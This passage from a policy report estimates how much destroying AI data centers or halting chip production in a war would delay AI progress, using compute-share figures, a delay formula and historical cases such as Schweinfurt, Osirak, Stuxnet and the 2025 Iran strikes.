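| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

The five largest sites together have 4.4 gigawatts, or 28% of the power at all the tracked sites. Epoch AI estimates that the tracked sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The five largest therefore hold roughly 0.28 × 0.46, or 13%, of the world's AI compute. They have 4.9 million H100-equivalents, which is also about 13% of the roughly 38 million in the world, counting Nvidia's 2026 output.

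The next table extends this estimate to larger attacks, assuming that each destroys every chip at the sites it hits. The figure for ten sites relies partly on Epoch AI's mid-2026 projections. The last column shows how long an undamaged industry would take to add as much compute as the attack destroyed. If the stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, replacing a share *s* of it takes ln(1 + *s*) / ln 2.5 years.

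| Sites destroyed | H100-equivalents lost | Share of world AI compute | Peacetime growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | 1.5 million | 4% (range 2–6%) | 2 weeks |
| The five largest | 4.9 million | 13% (8–22%) | 7 weeks |
| The ten largest | About 7 million | 18% (12–32%) | 9 weeks |
| All 99 that Epoch AI tracks | About 17 million | 46% (30–79%) | 5 months |

An attack on ten sites would probably leave more than four fifths of the world's AI compute intact. Even the loss of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's data would leave about half, in places that Epoch AI has not found or has not yet added. Many of these places are small and so less valuable to attack. The times in the last column apply only if chip production continues and companies have powered buildings ready for the new chips.

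The world share understates the effect on particular companies. OpenAI uses Stargate Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta, and Anthropic uses New Carlisle and part of Colossus 2, so an attack on these four sites would hit two of the leading developers. They would have to find capacity elsewhere, most likely from the big cloud companies, which would have to take chips away from other customers. A government could order this in wartime. The losses would then fall mostly on ordinary users of AI, and the most important training runs could resume within weeks or months.

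The largest sites also hold a growing share of the world's AI compute. In November 2025, Epoch AI found about 15% of it in 13 large American sites, and five sites now hold nearly that share. The compute at the largest site doubles every seven months, while sales of new compute double every nine. If both trends continue and the world's total compute grows as fast as sales, the largest site's share will rise by about 30% a year, from 4% now to about 5% at the end of 2027.

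Some sites are also close together. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, describes a group of Google campuses around Columbus, Ohio, one of which is across the street from Meta's. Texas has 15 of the sites that Epoch AI tracks, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. A regional power failure could therefore stop several sites that the table lists separately.

China's AI compute does not seem to be more concentrated than that of the United States. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's Horinger campus, one of China's largest, holds at most about 4% of the AI compute the country had at the end of 2025. Each country would therefore have to destroy many sites to remove most of the other's AI compute. But China would find it harder to replace its losses because its chip output is small.

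### How long the damage would last

How long a data center stays out of service depends mainly on whether its chips survive. The times below are rough judgments for a large AI site and assume no further attacks during repairs.

| Damage | What probably survives | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Buildings and most chips | Hours to weeks |
| Loss of power or cooling | Most chips | Hours to months, or longer if large transformers need replacing |
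| Destruction of buildings | Some chips | About eight months to two years |
| Destruction of chips | Copies of weights and data held elsewhere | Months in peacetime, years without Taiwan's plants |
| High-altitude nuclear burst | Very uncertain | Days to years |

Cyberattacks are among the first steps on MAIM's escalation ladder, and they usually do the least lasting damage. They can still destroy data, as hackers did in 2024 at a Russian data center with links to the military, according to Georgia Tech. A company with clean backups could reload its software and resume work once it found out how the attackers got in. If it suspected that they had altered a model during training, it might have to go back to an earlier saved version and repeat weeks of work. The effects could last longer if the attack made cooling or power equipment damage itself.

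A site that loses its electricity supply can sometimes run on diesel generators. But Epoch AI notes that some sites have far less backup capacity than they need at full load, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI sites. An outage at such a site would stop much of the computing without harming the chips. The length of the interruption would depend on spare parts. Technicians can replace a pump or a cable in days, but a large transformer can take years to obtain even in peacetime. The owner could instead move the chips to another building, if it had enough power and cooling.

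Buildings are easier to replace than chips. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Amazon has done it in as little as eight months. A gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion, of which about $12 billion goes to construction and land and $26 billion to servers and networks. A fire or a collapsed roof may leave many servers usable, but smoke, dust and water can ruin machines that the explosion never touched, as Amazon found in the Gulf. The United States has 5,427 data centers of all kinds, according to Stanford HAI (2026), but few could power or cool rescued racks of modern AI chips without a major refit.

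The effects of a high-altitude nuclear burst are much harder to predict. A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the atmosphere causes little or no blast on the ground, but its radiation knocks electrons loose in the upper air and produces an electromagnetic pulse over a very wide area. The first part of the pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and can damage electronics. A slower part drives currents through long power lines and can overload transformers.

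Most of the direct evidence dates from 1962. An American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out some streetlights in Hawaii, around 1,400 kilometres away, and Soviet tests damaged power and telephone lines in Kazakhstan. These tests are a poor guide to the effect on modern chips, which are far smaller and more delicate than 1962 electronics. Modern chips also often sit inside metal racks and buildings that block part of the electromagnetic pulse. Experts disagree about the effect on the grid. A commission set up by the US Congress warned in 2008 that one burst could cause a long and catastrophic blackout over much of the country. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, concluded in 2019 that blackouts would probably be regional and that few large transformers would fail.

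If the industry's estimate is right and most servers survive, AI data centers might be running again within days or weeks. But if the pulse destroyed servers across a continent, the losses could exceed those from any limited conventional attack, because spreading chips over hundreds of sites would not protect them. The attacked country would also have to assume that a nuclear war had begun, and AI projects would no longer be its main concern.

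### Air defense, burial and dispersal

Air defense would be affordable for the largest sites. A Patriot battery, the American system used against aircraft and missiles, costs roughly $1 billion with its missiles. One battery for each of the five largest sites would cost about $5 billion, or about 3% of the $168 billion those sites cost at Epoch AI's rate. Giving all 99 tracked sites a battery each would cost about $100 billion, or 17% of their value.

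Scarcity is the harder problem, because air bases, ports, cities and chip plants would need the same air defense batteries. The newest Patriot interceptors cost about $4 million each, perhaps a hundred times as much as a Shahed drone, and factories make only hundreds a year. Attackers can exploit this by making defenders use up their interceptors, and RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* lists depleting air defense stocks among the aims that Iran's strikes served. Guns, jammers and small interceptor drones are much cheaper to use against slow drones, but they would do little against ballistic missiles. A site that relied on them could therefore be quite well protected against the kind of attack Amazon suffered but still exposed to China's best weapons.

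Underground data centers would be harder to destroy. The UAE was considering them by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Their cost would depend on the ground and the depth. A gigawatt site above ground costs $38 billion, including $12 billion for construction, according to Epoch AI's figures. If burial doubled the construction cost, the site would cost $50 billion, about a third more. If burial tripled the construction cost, the site would cost nearly two thirds more.

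Companies that can raise tens of billions for one site could probably afford the lower figure. The lost time might matter more. The largest sites are growing so fast that a project planned to match the current record would have less than a third of the new record's capacity if digging delayed it by a year. Much of the cooling equipment would also have to stay at the surface, because a gigawatt of computing produces a gigawatt of heat that has to escape, and so would the power lines. An attack could still shut the site down, but the chips, which would be the hardest part to replace in a war, would probably survive.

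Companies could also spread their chips over more places. If they had split the 4.4 gigawatts at the five largest sites among 44 sites of 100 megawatts each, an attack that destroyed five sites would remove half a gigawatt instead of 4.4. Smaller sites are also easier to fit into the existing grid. But each one needs its own land, permits, staff and power connection, and companies lose some of the savings from building on a large scale.

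Dispersal works better for running AI models than for training them. A company can send each user request or AI agent's task to any site that holds a copy of the model, so the sites hardly need to communicate. In training, the chips working on one model have to combine their results repeatedly, which is a strong reason to put them in the same place. A company can still train across several sites by giving each one a copy of the model and a share of the data, and having the sites exchange updates over fast fibre links. If one site fails, the others can continue more slowly from the last saved version.

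Training across several sites means paying for fibre links, and chips sit idle when one site waits for another. Exchanging updates less often reduces the waiting but can make the training less efficient. Companies are accepting these drawbacks even without a threat of war, partly because few places can supply several gigawatts at once. datacenterrichness describes training across campuses as a growing focus of the industry, with Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus as the leading examples. But a regional blackout would affect all the campuses in a group, and an attacker could cut the links between them. Sites in different regions that could each do useful work alone would offer the best protection.

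Keeping copies of model weights, code and training data far from the site that uses them is the cheapest precaution, though it makes theft easier. Storage costs almost nothing compared with the chips. AWS customers who had backups in other regions could carry on after the strikes, while those who stored everything in Bahrain lost it.

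## How much a loss of computing power would delay AI

Developers who still had their model weights after a war could go back to work, but with far fewer chips than they had planned for, and perhaps fewer than they had before it. The delay would depend on how much of AI's progress comes from adding chips rather than from better methods. It would also depend on whether methods keep improving when researchers can't get more chips, and the evidence conflicts most on this question.

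### A formula for the delay

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a company triples its compute and finds methods that need a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows ninefold.

Suppose that in peacetime compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and better algorithms multiply its value by a factor of *a*. Effective compute then grows by a factor of *a* × *g* each year, so its logarithm rises by ln *a* + ln *g*.

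Now suppose a war stops compute from growing for *T* years and leaves a share *s* of the existing chips in working order, while algorithms advance at a fraction *f* of their old pace. Over those years, better algorithms add *f* × *T* × ln *a*, and the destruction of chips subtracts ln(1/*s*). Peace would have added *T* × (ln *a* + ln *g*). If the old growth then resumes, AI stays behind by the difference. Dividing that by one year of peacetime growth gives the delay in years:

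*D = T × [1 − f × ln a / (ln a + ln g)] + ln(1/s) / (ln a + ln g)*

With *g* = 3, *a* = 3.5 and all existing chips intact, a four-year freeze would delay AI by 1.9 years if algorithms keep improving at their old pace (*f* = 1), by 2.9 years if they improve at half that pace, and by the full four years if they stop improving. Four years is the middle of the three to five years that the world might need to restore its 2026 output of AI chips.

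Destroying nine tenths of the chips adds about one year to the delay in each case, because effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year in peacetime. Losing the chip plants for four years would therefore usually delay AI longer than losing most of the data centers once.

The formula slightly underestimates the delay because it assumes that compute starts tripling every year as soon as the freeze ends. Returning to 2026 output would not be enough for that. The latest year's chips make up about 60% of the stock, so producing that many again would increase the stock by about 60% in the first year, compared with 150% at the recent growth rate. If output then grew 2.5-fold a year again, the delay would be about five months longer than the formula implies.

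It also slightly overstates the freeze, because some production would survive. If TSMC's Arizona plants replaced a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would add about 4.6 million H100-equivalents a year to a stock of roughly 38 million. After four years, this extra computing power would shorten the delay by only about two months.

### How fast compute and algorithms have been growing

A value of 3 for *g* fits 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The recent 2.5-fold growth in chip sales is a little slower, and well below the roughly sixfold growth that Epoch AI found for 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the industry's. Epoch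 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025.

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. One way is to track how much compute it takes to match an old model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between GPT-2's release in 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. It also cites an estimate of 3.2-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8), based on the falling price of running openly published models.

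Other estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes threefold progress a year but mentions an estimate of sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold. The estimates differ partly because people measure different things. Matching an old model can be much easier or harder than matching a recent one, and the price of running a model also depends on how its developer trained it.

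The table shows how these differences affect the delay caused by a four-year freeze. If algorithms stopped improving altogether, the delay would be four years in every row, not counting any added delay from destroyed chips.

| Peacetime growth per year | Delay if algorithms keep their old pace | Delay if they advance at half that pace | Added by destroying 90% of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 3×, algorithms 3.5× | 1.9 years | 2.9 years | 1.0 year |
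| Compute 2.5×, algorithms 3.5× | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Compute 4×, algorithms 3.5× | 2.1 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Compute 1.5×, algorithms 3.5× | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Compute 2.5×, algorithms 2.5× | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Compute 2.5×, algorithms 6× | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Compute 2.5×, algorithms 60× | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The fourth row covers the case where the AI boom was about to fade even without a war. Epoch AI points out that investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing quickly. In that case, a war would prevent less growth.

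If algorithms improve at half their old pace, the delay is between 2.4 and 3.1 years in every row, even though the assumed rate of algorithmic progress ranges from 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year. Knowing *f*, the pace of algorithmic progress during the freeze, would therefore help more than better measurements of *g* and *a*.

### What happens if better algorithms depend on more compute

METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. Compute grew exponentially over the same years, so the trend might not continue if compute growth slowed.

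Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments, then

*dA/dt ∝ A*<sup>1−β</sup> *× E*<sup>λ</sup>.

Here λ measures how much extra compute helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Compute growth then determines the growth of both parts of effective compute, so halving it halves the growth of the time horizon. The model leaves out research labour. With an allowance for staff, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by 45% rather than 50%.

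The model implies that each tenfold increase in training compute should lengthen the time horizon by the same factor, whether the AI model is small or large. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. A single slope fitted all 30 data points quite well, accounting for 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and tests. This rose to 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between size and training data. The slope implies that ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

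The test supports the link between training compute and time horizon, but not the claim that algorithmic progress depends on compute. It also covered only two families, and the gains seemed to level off a little for the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do them with 80% reliability would arrive seven years late. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

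These delays are so long because the slowdown never ends, which puts harder milestones further and further behind. A wartime freeze would end, but the same equation gives an idea of how much algorithms would improve during one. If β = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. With experimental compute fixed, four years of work would then make algorithms about 6 times as efficient, compared with 150 times at the old pace of 3.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale that is 36% of the old progress (*f* = 0.36), and the delay would be 3.2 years. If ideas got harder to find more slowly (β = 0.5), *f* would be about 0.5 and the delay 2.9 years.

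A longer freeze would delay AI by a larger share of the freeze's length, because researchers would use up the easier ideas. With β = 1, *f* would fall to about 0.2 over ten years and the delay would be nearly nine years. The delay would also slowly grow after any freeze, because efficiency in this model eventually depends only on how much compute is available for research. Later capabilities would arrive the full *T* years late, and losing nine tenths of the chips would add about two years instead of one.

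AI has already passed this forecast's starting point. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cited a finding that AI had a success rate of about 80% on software tasks that take people half an hour. The strongest models now often manage jobs of a day or more. A working month has about 21 days, so for a model that could just manage one-day jobs, the length of job it can do would have to double four or five more times to reach a month. At seven months per doubling, that would happen in mid-2029. A model that could already do four-day jobs would reach month-long ones in spring 2028. A war late in the decade might therefore come too late to delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks, in which case it would mostly delay more advanced capabilities.

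Whitfill and colleagues also explicitly assume that AI research cannot speed itself up without more compute. That assumption is weaker for the models of 2026, which do more of the research than earlier models did.

### How well research would go without new chips

Many important advances needed little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100s. The requirements are rising, and on current trends a typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. But even if a war destroyed nine tenths of the world's AI chips, the remaining 3.8 million H100-equivalents could support thousands of such projects at once. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also argues that algorithms can improve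 without more compute, citing DeepSeek-V3, whose developers came close to the best models despite limited hardware.

This suggests that *f* could be near 1, but Barnett counted only published experiments. Researchers also used compute for earlier failed attempts and for many later tests of whether an idea still worked in a large model. The data leave out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and cover only the first stage of training.

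Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to expect a much lower *f*. They removed innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, all the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Most of the measured progress between 2012 and 2023 seems to have come from two changes that help more as models grow. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

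Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold in small models and 77-fold at the scale of 2017, and that an early version of the transformer would have had an advantage of about 350-fold at the scale of 2023. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas therefore came from an old idea that became more useful as compute grew. Together the two changes account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured in logarithms. If only the other 12% had continued without growth in compute, *f* would be 0.12 and a four-year freeze would delay AI by 3.7 years.

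That is probably too pessimistic. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results to models hundreds or thousands of times larger. A wartime researcher who found something as good as the transformer could also use it immediately at 2026 scale, where its benefits would be large. The study stops in 2023, before developers taught models to reason at length before answering. It cites an estimate that this change was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, or about a year of progress in the formula, though it makes models more expensive to run.

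The other way to estimate *f* is from how easily researchers' labour can replace missing compute. Better planning, for example, might let them learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Labour can readily replace compute if the elasticity is above 1, but extra labour is almost useless without more compute if it is near zero.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute got cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought much more compute per employee. On this measure the elasticity is 2.58, so compute and labour are good substitutes. But the companies' best models were also growing, so an experiment on a model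 of that size became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the best models instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two results have opposite implications for whether AI could improve itself explosively without more chips, but they disagree less about what would happen if a war cut off the supply of new chips. If the best models stopped growing for lack of chips, companies could still run as many experiments near that size as before. Even under the pessimistic result, then, there is no reason to expect research to slow immediately, though adding more researchers, human or AI, would not speed it up.

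Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The result could be badly distorted if that fraction changed over the years, though it would be affected little if the fraction was constant but not exactly a third. The pay figures for several companies also come from job advertisements and similar sources.

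A value of *f* between 0.3 and 0.8 seems most plausible for a freeze of about four years. Researchers would have plenty of chips for small experiments and strong reasons to use them well, but they would lose the gains from growing scale. The delay would then be 57% to 84% of the freeze's length, or 2.3 to 3.4 years for a four-year freeze.

Destroying existing chips would reduce *f* as well as *s*. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how long agreements to restrain AI could last, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so research with a tenth of the chips would run at 32% of its old speed. If algorithms would have kept improving at their old pace had no chips been destroyed, a four-year freeze would cause a delay of 4.3 years, compared with 1.9 years if all the chips survived. The destruction would add 2.4 years to the delay, more than twice as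 much as the formula gives when *f* stays the same.

### AI researchers that depend on the chips

AI's share of AI research is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. This could shorten the delay if the data centers survive, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, or better ones. The research workforce could therefore grow throughout a freeze even without hiring.

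How much that would help depends on the strength of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would keep accelerating without more compute or people only if each one-point rise in AI capability, on an index compiled by Epoch AI, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, which is too little, though it seems to be rising. They also warn that a shortage of compute for experiments could weaken the feedback, and a freeze would make that shortage more likely.

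If AI researchers did push *f* above 1, the delay would shrink further. With compute growing threefold a year in peacetime and algorithms improving 3.5-fold, *f* would have to reach about 1.9 to fully offset a freeze in compute. But the delay must be measured against peacetime, when AI researchers would have had more chips and would also have been getting faster, so rapid progress during a war would not prove that the war had caused no delay.

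The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* shows that the length of the delay depends heavily on whether the chips survive. It covers the final stretch from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Research on a given amount of compute becomes ten times as fast over this stretch. If compute doubles every six months, the first half of the stretch takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

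If compute is frozen at its starting level, the same equations give a total of about 32 months instead of 18. A war that stopped chip production just as this stretch began would delay its end by only about 14 months, even if the plants stayed closed for many years. If the war also destroyed nine tenths of the research compute and nobody replaced it, the stretch would take more than eight years. These figures depend on an assumed tenfold speed-up that nobody has observed, but they suggest that attacks on data centers would matter much more once AI did most of the research.

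An attack on the newest sites would remove more AI labour than their share of H100-equivalents implies, because newer chips are especially good at running agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Human researchers would remain, but they would have to take back work they had handed over to machines.

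### What could shorten the delay

Companies could move chips from serving users to research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so it could at most have doubled its research compute, which by the formula equals about three and a half months of progress. Anthropic would have gained less, because it already spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Developers may also be unable to redirect chips that cloud companies use to offer their models. Users pay for much of the research, so a company that stopped serving them would need money from elsewhere, most likely from its government.

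A government could go further and take chips from the rest of the economy. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The government could also pool rival companies' chips in a single project. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a post on an online forum, estimates that losing Taiwan would cut the flow of new compute to American AI companies 12- to 18-fold, but that pooling could give the leading company 2.5 times as much compute as it had. That would be a gain of nearly five months. Pooling creates no new chips, but it could bring forward the date when somebody first reaches a given capability.

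All these gains come only once, and the leading developers would have captured some of them in peacetime anyway, because their share of the world's compute is steadily growing. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and would reach about 80% within five years by growing a third faster than the rest of the industry.

Developers could also save time by continuing to train their existing models instead of starting again. They could let these models think for longer on hard problems, and could train for longer on the same chips. Companies now avoid very long training runs partly because better chips and methods would make the model outdated before it was finished, but no better chips would arrive during a freeze. Stretching a run from three months to a year would give one model four times as much compute, equivalent to about seven months of progress,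 though it would leave fewer chips for experiments.

### What could lengthen it

Some chips would fail during a freeze, though most would be fairly new when it began. If one chip in ten failed each year, 66% would still work after four years. The failures would add about two months to the delay, roughly cancelling the benefit of production in Arizona. If one in five failed each year, the failures would add four to five months. Repair crews could slow the decline by taking parts from broken servers, but shortages of simpler components, such as power supplies and network equipment, might make some working chips unusable.

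Lost investment could do more harm because it would slow the growth of computing power after the freeze. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. Further growth would then depend on savings, lenders and investors, and a war could use up the savings and scare off the lenders and investors. If compute only doubled each year after the war instead of tripling, AI would fall another two months behind each year, even if algorithms improved at their old pace again. If algorithmic progress depends on compute as Whitfill and colleagues assume, AI would fall more than four months further behind each year.

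A war could also scatter AI researchers. Some might go to military projects, and Chinese researchers at American companies might have to leave. Whitfill and colleagues include staff in a version of their model, using an estimate that labour makes up about two thirds of the research input at OpenAI and compute one third. If the pace of research is proportional to this combined input, losing half the researchers would slow algorithmic progress to about 63% of its old pace. In the basic four-year example, this would raise the delay from 1.9 years to 2.7. AI models could do some of the missing researchers' work, but less of it if the war also destroyed data centers.

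## What past attacks on industry and weapons programmes achieved

No country has had to rebuild an advanced chip industry after a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how long a country would need to make its own AI chips as an open research question. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from several states' attempts to hold back an enemy by wrecking an industry or a weapons programme. The delay was usually shorter than the attackers hoped.

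### Ball bearings and fuel in wartime Germany

In 1943 American planners looked for a product that the whole German war economy depended on, and chose ball bearings. Tanks, guns and aircraft all needed them, and plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's output of bearings. After the war the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official team, studied German records and questioned surviving leaders to find out what the bombing had achieved. Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987) reprints its summary.

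The first raid, in August 1943, cut Schweinfurt's bearing production to 35% of its earlier level. A second raid in October also did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not return for four months. In that time the German government put one official in charge, with unlimited priority for workers and materials. Factories spread their production over more sites, drew on large stocks and redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings. They could do this partly because the bombs had damaged the buildings much more than the machine tools inside. By the autumn of 1944 production had returned to its old level. The Survey found that the disruption had no measurable effect on essential war production.

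It is hard to say whether the Allied plan to bomb Germany's bearing plants was wrong or the Allies gave up too soon. The plants received only about 0.5 per cent of the bombs dropped in the air war. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later claimed that sustained attacks on all of them would have halted arms production within four months.

The bombers then turned to aircraft factories, and from February 1944 they hit every one they knew of. Germany still accepted 39,807 new aircraft that year, compared with 15,596 in 1942, because the industry had spare capacity and managers split production into small units. Yet by the spring the German air force could no longer resist effectively, because American escort fighters had shot down its experienced pilots.

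Germany made most of its aviation gasoline in a handful of synthetic oil plants, which the Allies began attacking in May 1944. The plants' output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 tons in September. Germany assigned as many as 350,000 people to repairing the industry, dispersing it and moving it underground, enough to restart individual plants quickly. Leuna, the largest, was partly working about ten days after the first attack. But the Allies kept attacking the plants after they were repaired. They bombed Leuna 22 times in about a year and held its average output to 9% of capacity.

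Germany's synthetic fuel plants were too large and complex to split up, and it had no alternative oil supply after Soviet troops took the Romanian oil fields in August 1944. Its fuel stocks lasted about six months. The plants also supplied nitrogen for explosives and hydrogen for synthetic rubber, so bombing them damaged industries that the bombers had not targeted. In early 1945 Germany massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet army, but the tanks ran out of fuel and the Soviets overran them. The shortage lasted until the war ended.

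### Attacks on secret weapons programmes

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the best-known attempt to delay a weapons programme with a single raid. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built research reactor near Baghdad before it started running. Israel wanted to stop Iraq from using the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb, and in that narrow sense the raid succeeded, since Iraq never got a replacement.

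The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack also created the programme it was meant to prevent. Until then Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option without a firm decision. Afterwards it began a secret effort to enrich uranium. This route was harder and slower than plutonium, but Iraq put far more people and money into it. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, has cited figures suggesting that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Braut-Hegghammer concluded that ten years after the attack Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability.

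Defenders of the raid can answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. The raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb, but how long depends on whether Iraq could have diverted material from a reactor that French technicians and international inspectors were watching. Iraq's weapons programme ended only after it lost the 1991 war and United Nations inspectors dismantled its equipment.

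Israel had a clearer success in 2007, when it bombed a reactor in eastern Syria. There is no sign that Syria ever rebuilt it. Syria had relied on North Korean help, which made the reactor hard to replace, and civil war broke out four years later. The case may therefore be a poor guide to how a rich industrial power would respond.

Sabotage by computer has a weaker record. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. It made them spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, according to the journalist David Sanger. Ivanka Barzashka examined inspectors' data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) and found that Iran's enrichment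 capacity had kept growing. Iran had spare centrifuges, and once the worm was discovered in 2010, engineers could remove it and improve their defences. The official estimate therefore looks too high, though Iran might have expanded faster without the worm.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war. Israel killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. American forces hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the complex at Isfahan. They used 30,000-pound bombs against Fordow, which is deep underground. President Trump said Iran would never rebuild.

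Official estimates of how long the Israeli and US strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to many years. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, lists several of them together. The White House's *Experts Agree* (2025) includes the CIA director's statement, and the Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman leaning towards two years. Ynet's *Attacks on Iran set back nuclear program by a year or two* cites a CNN report that Israeli officials privately expected a much shorter delay than their government had announced.

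| Who made the estimate | Delay | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked June 2025 | A few months | The nuclear programme, with low confidence |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Months | Time until Iran could enrich uranium again |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | One to two years | The nuclear programme |
| Israeli officials, according to CNN | About two years | The nuclear programme |
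| CIA director, June 2025 | Years | Time to rebuild several key sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | Many years | Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons |

Some of these figures are compatible, because Iran could need years to rebuild Fordow but only months to make a bomb, if it could make one without Fordow. Politics also contributed to the disagreement. The governments that had ordered the strikes published the longest estimates, and the White House called the lowest one "flat-out wrong".

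Later evidence favours the lower end. In May 2026 Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that American agencies thought before the June 2025 war that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and after it that Iran would need nine months to a year. That is a delay of about six months, even though the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. These times run from a decision to build a weapon, which Iran had apparently not made, so the fact that Iran has not built a bomb since then does not prove the estimate wrong.

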